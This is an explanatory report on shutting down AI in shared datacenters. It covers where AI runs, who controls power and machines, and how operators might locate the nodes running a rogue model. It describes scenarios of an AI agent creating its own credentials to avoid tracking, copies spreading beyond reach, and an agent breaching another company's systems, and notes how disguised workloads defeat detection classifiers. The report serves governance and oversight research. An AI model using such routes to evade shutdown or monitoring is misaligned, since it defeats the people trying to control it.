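# Shared datacenters and the difficulty of shutting down AI without shutting down critical services

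## What is shared when AI runs in the same datacenter as other services?

A datacenter is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses many computers and the power supply, cooling equipment and network links they need. Banks, hospitals, governments and telephone companies do much of their computing in datacenters, as do companies that develop artificial intelligence. AI may run in the same building as these other services because shared capacity is often cheaper and quicker to obtain than a new site. A building that holds both AI and non-AI computing is a mixed facility.

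Sharing a datacenter becomes a problem when someone has to stop an AI system quickly. An AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) might be breaking into other companies' computers, or human oversight might fail to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, a situation called loss of control. American lawmakers have proposed requiring "AI kill switches" for such emergencies. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) describe possible switches ranging from one that disconnects a single chip to one that disconnects an entire datacenter in *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They warn that broader actions may cause more collateral disruption, and point out that whoever has technical control of a switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI.

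A workload is a program or group of programs that serves one purpose, such as a bank's payment system. A selective halt stops a chosen AI workload, or the machines that run it, while everything else continues. A facility shutdown stops every machine in a building or site, whatever it is running. A facility shutdown is dangerous mainly because it might take down critical systems, meaning those whose interruption endangers life, public safety or essential economic functions.

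The difficulty of shutting down only the AI depends a good deal on whether the datacenter is being used for training or inference. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests or drive agents. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect large training runs to take place in a few large datacenters so long as no agreement restricts them, although developers could spread a run over many smaller sites to hide it. Inference is more scattered because it includes every running copy of a deployed model, and monitoring it requires knowing where all the copies are.

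### One request, from a phone to a chip

When a person types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the app looks up the chatbot's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, then sends the question over the phone network and the internet to a datacenter. The software company Red Hat (2026) traced a request to a model on Amazon's cloud. The request reaches a load balancer, which spreads traffic over several machines, and then a gateway, a program that matches each request to the right service. All the inference services in the cluster share this gateway.

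Some component also has to check that the user is allowed to use the model. In the design in *Automated Dynamic AI Inference Scaling on HPC-Infrastructure* (2025), the gateway checks a key in the request against a database of valid keys. It then looks up in a table which nodes (individual servers) are running the requested model.

A popular model runs as many copies, called replicas, each able to take requests independently. A router chooses which replica handles each request. According to *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026), routers balance how busy each replica is against whether it still holds stored results from earlier text, which save it from repeating work. Losing the router may not stop the model. In Red Hat's example, if the router becomes unreachable, the gateway falls back to ordinary load balancing and the model keeps serving requests. An operator can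 set the gateway to drop requests instead.

The chosen replica runs on accelerators, chips that do AI's parallel arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. A model is often too large for one chip. The AI company Anthropic splits its Claude models across "tens of chips or more", according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The chips produce the answer a fragment at a time, and the text travels back through the gateway to the phone.

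AI and other services also share the control plane, the software that starts, stops and authorises workloads. Its scheduler decides which node runs each workload and replaces workloads that fail. The control plane never handles the user's question, but the machines that do may be unable to find one another without it.

### Five layers of sharing

Almost every component in that chain can also serve other customers. These components fall into five layers: the site, the network, common software services, the individual server or chip, and the AI model.

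AI and other services in the same datacenter share its power, cooling and staff. *Enhancing Grid Resilience for Giga-Watt Scale Data Centers* (Ghosh and Sadi, 2025) attributes 40 to 50 percent of a datacenter's electrical load to servers, storage and network devices, and another 30 to 40 percent to cooling. Its example is a campus of five buildings, each drawing 200 megawatts, behind one substation. A fault inside one building need not affect the other four, but within a building the same power and cooling serve AI and other work, so shutting down the site stops both. Google Cloud (2026) reported that when a Google building in London lost power on 20 October 2026, its servers, local storage and network hardware went down together. Failover, the automatic transfer of work to healthy machines or sites, then overloaded Google's neighbouring datacenters.

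Cutting the network leaves the machines running. In December 2020, about 60 percent of the virtual machines (rented software computers) in one of Google's London zones became unreachable from outside for 84 minutes, while communication inside the zone largely worked, according to Google Cloud. A similar cut would stop a chatbot from answering outside users and an agent from reaching outside computers, but a training run with all its data on site could continue. Other customers sharing the provider's infrastructure would lose their connections if they used the same links. Shutting down network equipment can also affect people far from any AI. In June 2026, a fire in a Delhi building forced an emergency power shutdown of network equipment there. The site held no computing, but Google Cloud (2026) reported intermittent delays for traffic from Delhi, Chennai and Mumbai.

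Many tenants rely on the same software services, including identity checks, storage, databases and the control plane. In June 2025 a faulty update left Google's cloud unable to authorise requests properly, according to the network-monitoring firm ThousandEyes. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* lists OpenAI among the companies affected, alongside the shopping platform Shopify and the internet-services company Cloudflare.

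Stopping a shared service blocks sign-ins and new work, but it may leave the AI running. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes an example from October 2025. A software fault erased the DNS addresses of a database that many other Amazon services in Northern Virginia depend on. Some customers could not sign in to their management console, and attempts to launch new virtual machines failed for hours. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout, but they became harder to manage. Once a physical server's link to the management system had expired, the system had to renew it before the virtual machines on that server could change state. An operator trying to halt an AI workload through the normal controls could well have run into the same obstacle.

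OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes a similar failure of the company's own control planes. In December 2024, new monitoring software overwhelmed the control planes of most of its large clusters. The machines serving the models could run largely without a control plane, but they needed it to look up one another's addresses. Services began to fail as stored addresses expired over the next 20 minutes. Engineers found the cause almost at once, but they could not remove the software because doing so required the control plane. Full recovery took more than four hours. Disabling this layer can therefore stop a model, but only after a delay, and it also locks out the engineers who run the system.

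Sharing can extend to individual servers and chips. An accelerator typically processes a batch of requests at once, as *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* describes, so stopping it interrupts every request in the batch. Chips can also be reassigned from one model to another. *Tangram* (2025) describes "serverless" services in which a controller loads a model onto idle GPUs when a request arrives, gives it exclusive use of them, and evicts it after a short idle period to free the GPUs for others. A list of the chips running a particular model could therefore be out of date within minutes. Stopping one node disables the replica that depends on it but does little to stop the AI system as a whole, because the router, which distributes requests over the available replicas in *Multi-Layer Scheduling for MoE-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), can send new requests to the remaining ones.

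Finally, other services may call the model itself, as when a bank's help desk uses it to draft replies. Shutting down the model removes that function from each of those services, wherever they run, unless they can use another model instead. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes a gateway that can pass requests to more than 100 AI providers and supports fallbacks from one to another. A service with such a fallback might switch models with little interruption.

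### Three kinds of site, and who holds the switch

The research group Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings that run hardware specialised for AI and share a hardware owner or operator. A dedicated AI campus is the purest case, since it does little besides AI. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, draws 1,246 megawatts. Shutting down such a campus comes close to stopping only the targeted AI, at least if the whole campus is working on one training run.

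The developer does not always own the campus, though. Epoch AI's records list Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and of a campus in New Carlisle that belongs to Amazon. Ji reported in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that Anthropic's agreement of May 2026 covers all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 GPUs. Musk publicly reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, took this to mean that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. Dedicated campuses can also serve users as well as train models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) describes a plan to answer Claude subscribers' requests at Colossus 1, so shutting that site down would interrupt a public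 service.

A hyperscale cloud region is a cluster of datacenters in one area from which a very large provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, rents computing to many tenants. Each region is divided into availability zones, which are designed to fail independently. The provider controls the machines and the control plane, the software that manages them. A tenant can stop only its own workloads. A developer whose model runs on several clouds may need each provider's help to change or stop it. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. By 16 September 2025, its fix for a routing bug had reached its own platforms and Google's but was still being rolled out on Amazon's. An emergency stop could be much faster than a routine bug fix, but it would have to reach the same platforms.

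The owner of a colocation facility rents space, power and cooling to tenants who install their own computers. The owner runs the chillers and can cut the power, but normally cannot log in to the tenants' computers. Tenants can switch off their own computers. In October 2023, a chiller upgrade went wrong at a Singapore facility belonging to Equinix, a colocation company. ThousandEyes reported outages at two banks, DBS and Citibank, and at the mobile operator redONE.

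Part of Google's Netherlands region is in another company's building. In July 2026, a power disturbance there disabled the cooling, and the temperature in one hall reached 44°C. Google Cloud (2026) reported that the building's operator repaired the power and cooling, while Google's engineers shut down the machines they could still reach.

| Kind of site | Who can cut power and cooling | Who can stop the machines | Who can stop the AI workload |
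|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI campus | Campus owner, sometimes the developer | Owner or developer, depending on the lease | Developer |
| Hyperscale cloud region | Cloud provider or its landlord | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, or the tenant running the model |
| Colocation facility | Building owner | Tenant that installed them | Tenant, or its own customer |

Outsiders may not know which company to contact. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that even with satellite images and permits, the chip owner and the user of a datacenter "may be unclear".

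### A hospital and a chatbot in one region

Many hospitals keep patient records in software from the company Epic. Microsoft (2023) announced that Mount Sinai Health System in New York could run its large Epic database on dedicated machines in Microsoft's cloud, Azure. By November 2025, Microsoft (2025) was offering a type of virtual machine suited to Epic databases in four American Azure regions. A hospital could keep its records in one of these regions while a chatbot company runs some of its replicas there.

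Switching off the chatbot's model would not affect the hospital's records. But Microsoft markets AI tools to hospitals alongside records hosting, so the hospital might also use a tool that drafts clinical notes with the same model, and that tool would stop working. Shutting down only the servers that run the chatbot would not affect a database on dedicated machines either, but the chatbot's replicas in other regions would keep responding to users.

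Shared services can make it hard to shut down the chatbot without disrupting the hospital. If hospital staff sign in through the region's identity service, disabling it could lock them out of the records while the chatbot's running replicas kept working for a time. Cutting the region's outside connections would cut off both the chatbot's users and the hospital's wards. Blocking only the chatbot's network addresses would be far narrower, provided that no other service used them. If the two systems are in the same building, cutting its power takes both down. A hospital with a standby copy in another zone could recover its records there, if failover worked, but the chatbot's replicas in other zones would still be running.

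## Why is AI computing shared, and how much of it is?

A hospital's records and a chatbot can share a building largely because idle computers still cost money. Use of most online services rises and falls over the day, and their operators buy enough machines for the busiest hours. They can recover some of the cost by using the spare capacity for less urgent work.

### Filling idle machines

In 2015, Google published an estimate of the savings for Borg, the scheduler that assigns work to the company's machines. Borg distinguishes production jobs, which users depend on directly, from batch jobs, which can wait. Production jobs reserve enough capacity for rare surges in use but seldom need all of it, so Borg runs batch jobs on the spare capacity and kills them if production jobs need it back. In Google's shared clusters, 98 percent of machines ran both kinds of job at once.

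Google's engineers simulated the real workloads of 15 large clusters from 1 October 2014 to measure how many more machines separate clusters would require. They removed machines at random, repacking all the work from scratch each time, until it no longer fitted. This gave the smallest size at which each shared cluster could run all its work. Splitting production and batch work into separate clusters required 20 to 30 percent more machines in the median case. Giving the heaviest users private clusters required 20 to 150 percent more. Sharing slowed programs by only about 3 percent.

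These numbers describe one company's work on ordinary processors more than a decade ago, and they are a poor guide to the cost of separating AI from critical systems. Borg saved machines by running two kinds of work on the same machine. A chatbot and a bank's payment system are much less likely to share one, because the chatbot needs accelerators and the payment system does not. Moving the two into different buildings might well lose savings on power, cooling and staff, but the Borg estimate did not include those.

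### AI mostly shares its chips with other AI

Accelerators also have idle capacity. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026), from the research lab OpenInfer, explains that when a chip serves a model, its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Companies have responded much as Google did with Borg.

The Chinese company Tencent runs urgent requests and batch jobs, such as document processing, on the same GPUs. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that pauses the batch job within a millisecond when an urgent request arrives, then resumes it once no urgent work has run for long enough. On 8,054 GPUs in production, this raised average utilisation by 34.6 percent and saved the equivalent of 2,170 GPUs, while urgent answers took less than 5 percent longer to begin. Tencent can therefore stop one workload on a GPU and leave the other running,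 but only because it decided in advance which one to pause.

Alibaba's AI jobs share clusters more than they share individual chips. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a production cluster of 10,365 GPUs in October 2024. Training and live inference keep their GPUs until they finish, while cheaper "spot" tasks use the remaining GPUs and can be evicted at any time. The eviction rate for spot tasks averaged about 50 percent and peaked above 93 percent. In 2020, 80 percent of requests in Alibaba's production clusters were for part of a GPU. By 2024, nearly all were for whole GPUs, and 70 percent were for a full node of eight. Halting one of these nodes would usually interrupt only one job, so a selective halt would be simpler than in 2020.

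In *Serving Models, Fast and Slow*, Microsoft researchers Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that when a cloud provider kept separate pools of GPUs for urgent and batch requests, the urgent pool sat well below capacity in quiet hours. They combined the pools and adjusted the number of model copies to match forecast demand. In simulations based on real requests, this saved up to 25 percent of GPU-hours. Each virtual machine ran only one copy of a model at a time, but its users could change. A provider can lease idle copies to outside customers and take them back in about a minute when its own products need them.

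Google's fleet of TPUs for internal work also mixes training, live serving and bulk inference, according to *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025). The paper contrasts this fleet with those behind services such as search and email, which traditionally run on general-purpose processors.

None of these papers describes a bank's or a hospital's software running on the same accelerator as a chatbot. AI and critical systems are far more likely to share a building, a network or common software services. Chips may be shared more deeply in the future, but most AI programs are written as if they have the whole chip. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* reports that an existing feature can recover a quarter of a GPU for programs written to share, but only a tenth for ordinary jobs.

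### Staying close to users and data

Some AI is hard to move away from other services because it is part of them. When someone opens Facebook, the software that assembles the news feed may call an AI model to choose what to show. *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure* explains that Meta uses the same tool to place copies of such models and pieces of its databases across its regions. All of Meta's products draw servers from a common pool. Moving the recommendation models to a remote AI campus would add a long network trip to work that users expect to finish almost instantly.

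Distance matters less for a chatbot. Jaiswal and colleagues put typical network delay between American cloud regions at about 50 milliseconds, while the services they studied allow from a second to a minute for an answer to begin. Microsoft's routing system can therefore choose a region by distance, network delay or how busy each region is. Li and Du (2026) note in *HACO* that modern serving platforms may not always run the same request in the same place. A provider could serve many chatbot users from a few large AI sites, unless laws restrict where their data can go. If it uses ordinary cloud regions instead, spare capacity is probably a bigger reason than speed.

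To keep training near its data, Meta's scheduler picks a region for each training job, copies the data there if necessary and assigns GPUs in the same region. Most of Meta's other services can spread across several datacenters in a region without running much slower, but a large training run cannot, because its chips exchange data constantly.

### The move to dedicated campuses

That constant exchange is one reason developers have built ever larger clusters for training. In a training run, thousands of GPUs work in step, so a single slow chip can delay all the others. Meta (2025) reports that its typical training job grew from 128 GPUs to 4,000 as it began to train large language models. In late 2023, Meta built two clusters of 24,000 GPUs, each sized to use all the power in one datacenter building.

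For the next cluster, Meta emptied five datacenters and installed 129,000 GPUs. The job took months and involved moving thousands of racks. Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice president, said that the buildings were "serving live workloads" and that the company had to clear them without outages that users would notice (Oladimeji, 2025, *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*). Meta owns all its applications and can move them between regions. *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure* points out that public clouds lack that flexibility with their customers' applications. A cloud provider would probably need its tenants' cooperation to turn a mixed facility into a dedicated one, and neither it nor Meta could do so during an emergency.

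The largest sites have grown quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single AI datacenter has doubled every seven months since August 2024. After Colossus 2, the largest sites in Epoch AI's database by power for computing equipment are these:

- Amazon's New Carlisle: 1,037 megawatts
- Stargate Abilene, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses: 824 megawatts
- Meta's Prometheus: 676 megawatts
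- Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta: 636 megawatts

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, compared with the average of about 800 megawatts used by the city of San Diego.

*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift from datacenters scattered near users to concentrated AI clusters. The researchers used language models to identify the AI sites, so their map is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's satellite images and permits.

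A dedicated cluster does not always have a site to itself. Meta reports that its Prometheus cluster spans several conventional datacenter buildings, weatherproof tents and neighbouring colocation facilities. Cutting power to all of them could affect other companies if they rent space in the same colocation facilities.

An AI datacenter also contains equipment other than accelerators. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of 83,000 GPUs in five buildings that draw about 30 megawatts each. Among the GPU racks are racks of ordinary processors, storage and network equipment that prepare data and deliver it to the GPUs. Losing this equipment would mostly harm the AI it supports. But the cluster, like Colossus 1, can handle inference as well as training, so the effects of a shutdown would depend on what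 the cluster was being used for that day.

### Nobody has measured the split

There appears to be no published figure for the share of AI computing that takes place in dedicated rather than mixed facilities. The closest is Epoch AI's estimate that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database focuses on AI-optimised facilities that opened in 2024 or later.

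The 46 percent of capacity in Epoch AI's database may not all be at dedicated sites, because the database counts only AI chips and a campus could also hold other computing. The other 54 percent includes sites that are too small, too old or too obscure for the database. Some of those may do nothing but AI, but others are probably mixed. A standard Amazon datacenter can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips with little outward sign of them, because it lacks the conspicuous cooling equipment that Epoch AI looks for in satellite images.

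AI's overall share of datacenter work also does not show how much AI runs alongside other services. *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure* calls AI the largest single category of datacenter workload and predicts that it will take more than half of datacenter power before the end of the decade. AI could reach that share in the same buildings as other services or in separate ones.

The premise that AI and critical services run side by side is therefore sound for ordinary cloud regions and colocation facilities, but much weaker for the largest training clusters. It is unknown how much AI computing happens in each kind of facility, or how often a facility that mixes AI with other computing holds a critical system.

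### Running a model takes far less than training it

Even a good estimate of the split would not show where a dangerous model could run, because running a single copy takes little hardware. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

During training, the computer runs each fragment of text through the model to predict what comes next, then works backwards to calculate how every weight should change. The two steps together take roughly three times as many operations as the prediction alone. The computer has to do this for trillions of fragments, so finishing within months requires thousands of chips working at once.

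A trained model only has to make predictions for the requests it receives. Running it mainly requires enough memory to hold its weights. At one byte per weight, Llama 3 405B takes up 405 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with eight of them has 640, which leaves some room for the requests themselves. At eight GPUs per copy, the 16,000 GPUs that trained the model could run about 2,000 copies of it. Larger models need more hardware per copy (Anthropic uses tens of chips or more for Claude), but still only a small fraction of a training cluster.

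A company that serves a model to millions of users needs large sites for inference, whereas someone who wants to run a few copies of a dangerous model does not. Mughees and colleagues describe the power requirements of training and inference as comparable, although demand for inference may be lower at any one site. Inference also follows users' daily habits, and operators can seldom postpone it.

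*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes the sites able to run an AI system as "more numerous, smaller and less visible" than those able to produce it. It gives the hypothetical example of a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation facility. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Shutting down the campus where the developer trained the original model would not stop the agent.

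To run a model, a site needs a copy of the weights as well as enough hardware. For a closed model, only the developer, its cloud partners, its licensees and anyone who has stolen the weights have a copy. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so any site with enough chips can run it, and a small model may need only one chip.

Those chips don't have to be together in a cluster built for AI. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) describes running language models on whatever mix of GPUs other users of a shared cluster leave idle. The method suits jobs that can tolerate delays, and it cut the running time of one application by 98.1 percent. An agent working through a long list of tasks might also tolerate delays, and could then run on machines that people don't usually think of as AI infrastructure.

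Individual sites differ, but AI work typically shares the five layers as follows:

| Kind of AI work | Site | Network | Software services | Server or chip | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Mostly with other AI | Own links between chips; outside links may be shared | Often with the same company's other work | Rarely during a run | Not yet in use by other services |
| Large-scale inference | Often with non-AI services | Usually | Usually | Mostly with other AI work | With many outside services |
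| Privately deployed model | Often with other tenants | Often | In a cloud, usually; on the firm's own machines, less so | Sometimes | Mostly within one organisation |
| Small open-weight model | Anything from a cloud region to an office | Usually | Varies | Often | Each deployer runs its own copy |

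## How can anyone tell which machines are running a given AI system?

Shutting down one AI system while leaving other services running requires a list of the nodes that run it. For a training run on a dedicated campus, the developer's scheduler already has this list, which may include most of the site's nodes. The nodes running a deployed model are harder to identify because its replicas may be spread across many cloud regions and colocation facilities, and the list changes whenever a scheduler starts or moves a replica.

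### What each party can see

The developer knows where it has deployed its own replicas. It can also see which customer accounts send requests and with which access keys (secret codes that identify a customer's software), but it may not be able to see anything more. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it, and that the user may be a third party. In the hypothetical case from Colgan and colleagues, where a firm runs a licensed model on leased capacity, the developer would have a contract with the firm but no list of the machines it uses.

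A developer that knows where its model is running may still not know where its agents are acting, because an agent can operate computers elsewhere. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, in July 2026, but OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

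A cloud provider knows which tenant rents each machine, and can usually see how busy the chips are and which machines exchange traffic. But it may not know what the tenant is running on them. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a large commercial training platform whose engineers could see which machines each tenant rented, but not how many jobs the tenant was running or which machines worked on which job. A provider that offers a model as its own service should know much more, because its own software assigns copies of the model to machines.

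The owner of a colocation building sees even less, only the power each tenant draws and the cables that enter the tenant's space. Mughees and colleagues explain that training keeps thousands of accelerators near full power for days or months, but that a large part of the fleet can go idle at once, so the site's power drops towards 20 to 25 percent within seconds and recovers just as fast. Power demand from inference varies more randomly. An owner might therefore guess from the power draw that a tenant is training a large model, but wouldn't know which model it is.

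Governments get most of their information about AI systems from companies, which have been required to report on training. Ansari compared the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, with a revoked American reporting order and Britain's emerging code of practice. All three base their thresholds on training, and none attaches a duty to inference. A regulator could therefore know that a company had trained a very large model but have no record of where it runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a system that starts with declarations of computing clusters, whose known locations could later guide enforcement. Tracking chips' locations could help check those declarations, but it would not reveal what the chips were running.

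### Job records, bills and identity checks

The quickest way to find the machines running an AI system is to look them up in the operator's records. The inventory lists nodes and chips, and the scheduler records which job is on which node. If each job is also labelled with its exact model and version, one query might find every machine running the system. This works best within a single company that enforces its own labelling rules. A tenant that rents whole machines can run its own scheduler on them, in which case any labels are in the tenant's records rather than the provider's.

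Billing records are more uniform, but they answer a different question. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total computing to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, twice a year. For each customer, the provider would multiply four numbers:

*Total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators*

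Suppose a customer rents 1,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and runs them at 40 percent of that peak for 30 days. That customer would use about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the European threshold. A customer running one copy of a model on a single server with eight such chips would use about 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> in the same month, less than a thousandth of the threshold. An audit of this kind could find a customer with a big training run, but it would do little to distinguish someone running one dangerous replica from any other small customer. A six-month total also would not identify a node.

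Identity checks link a tenant to people an investigator can contact. Banks already run "know your customer" checks against money laundering, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes extending them to anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing. Under the checks described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a cloud provider would verify the customer's real owners, key personnel and stated purpose. The provider could also count the chip-hours each customer uses and raise a warning as the total nears a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

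In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to the law firm Baker Botts in *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, the duty would extend to providers' foreign resellers, and providers would also have to tell the government when foreign customers trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The policy database AGORA, in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

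A newer export-control rule covers some of the same customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that it would bring far more scrutiny to chip sales to third-party datacenters in other countries. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, since 19 November 2026 a licence has been required for advanced chips in datacenters that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. To comply, operators will probably have to find out who owns their customers, but they will not have to find out which models those customers run.

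Such checks also suit training better than inference. A training customer is usually a large, identifiable company committing to a long job, whereas Ansari notes that inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by other programs. A verified customer can also lose track of its own accounts. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the agent creates more credentials for itself under the firm's genuine billing relationship, so nobody has a full list of what the agent can access.

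### Following a network address

An investigation may begin with a company that notices an intruder. The company's logs will usually contain the network address from which the intruder connected. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives tracing such an address as an example of how authorities might find the hardware behind a rogue AI.

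Tracing an AI agent from an IP address to the machines running its model would usually take several steps. The address leads to a network or cloud provider, whose records may identify the tenant using it at the time. If the machine at that address runs only the agent's tools and the model runs elsewhere, the tenant's logs would have to show which AI service the tools were calling, and that service's logs would have to show which account made the calls. Each company would have to keep the right records and hand them over quickly, possibly across borders.

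Tracing an agent's requests may not lead to a particular node. The router may have spread them over many replicas, so the logs might list hundreds of nodes that each handled a few seconds of the agent's work. An account or key would be a better target than any of those nodes. If the agent is running on its own private copy of the model, tracing could lead to a single server.

Barnett and colleagues consider a hopeful case, in which a rogue AI has spread to only a few datacenters that are easy to locate, and a much worse one, in which many copies are on consumer computers or a network of hijacked machines. They warn that tracking could be "very difficult or effectively impossible" in the worse case.

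### Recognising a workload by its behaviour

When records are missing or suspect, an investigator can try to infer what a chip is doing from physical signs. Researchers have made quick progress on this since 2025, mainly because proposed treaties to restrict training would require a way to detect it.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, for detecting AI training on Nvidia GPUs. It uses nine measurements that the GPUs already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent datacenter chip. Of these, 867 were training runs and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining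 and idle chips. The classifier identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the non-training examples.

The classifier also worked on new chips. When the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was more than 99 percent accurate every time. A classifier trained on only one consumer GPU did much worse, often scoring below 50 percent on datacenter chips. The most serious failures came when workloads were deliberately disguised. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent against the hardest disguises that were not in the training data. The headline figure also measures only how well the classifier separates training from everything else. A deployed chatbot falls into the same category as a weather simulation, which limits the classifier's use to someone trying to find and stop the chatbot.

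Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI computing apart with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training is recognizable mainly by a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights, a step that depends on how fast the chip can move data to and from memory. Inference does not produce the same dip.

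Despite its accuracy, the test was narrow. It used a single chip, and the largest model had 21 billion weights, compared with 405 billion for Llama 3 405B. The inference recordings covered processing a prompt but not generating an answer, which takes up most of the time a chatbot's users spend waiting. Most of the non-AI workloads were single operations, such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices, rather than complete applications. An inspector would also need physical access to attach the probe, so putting one on every GPU in a cloud region seems impractical.

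A meter on the whole building would be more practical. The chips in a large training run pause together about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulated power data, it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The main workload in the simulation took 90 percent of the computing power, so the result is most relevant to a dedicated campus. Other machines with a similar cycle can also set off the detector.

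AI workloads would be harder to identify from power use in a facility that also runs other services. Sharing hardware can obscure the pattern even when all the workloads are AI. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a pool of GPUs in which inference has priority and training uses whatever is left, and finds that the combination evens out total demand. A meter at the building's entrance also cannot show which racks to stop.

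Network traffic can show which machines are working together, at least for training. Jiang and colleagues' system relies on the fact that GPUs in different servers exchange data only if they are working on the same training job. It groups every pair of GPUs that communicate, then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. It identified 19 training jobs from one minute of traffic in a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, and the internal teams running them confirmed the result. This is most of the information a provider needs to halt one job without stopping the others, but the provider would still have to learn from the tenant which of the 19 jobs was dangerous.

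Monitoring traffic at the network switches would probably miss much inference. When a model fits on one server, its internal traffic moves between chips inside that server and does not pass through the switches. Separate replicas do not need to exchange data as training chips do, so the traffic would not show that they are copies of one model.

Recognising a specific model is harder than recognising training, and few studies have attempted it. The closest work that Rahman and Tajdari describe is an earlier system called WAVE, which sorted inference workloads into families with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. Its measuring tool increased running time by 1,200 to 5,300 percent, far too much for continuous use.

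### Why an accurate classifier can flag mostly the wrong machines

Suppose someone builds a classifier for one particular model. It flags 95 percent of the nodes running the model (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 percent of the rest (its specificity). An operator uses it on a mixed facility with 10,000 nodes, 2 percent of which are running the model.

The classifier flags 190 of the 200 nodes running the model and 5 percent of the other 9,800, which is 490. Only 28 percent of the 680 nodes on the operator's list are therefore running the model. Halting all 680 would interrupt 490 nodes that are not running the model and leave ten replicas running, assuming one replica per node.

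Laboratory results can hide this problem because their test sets contain so many examples of training. Training made up 62 percent of Rahman and Tajdari's runs, and about 97 percent of their classifier's alarms were correct. If 2 percent of 10,000 nodes were training, the same error rates would produce about 198 correct alarms and 300 false ones. The 198 correct alarms might also come from several different training runs.

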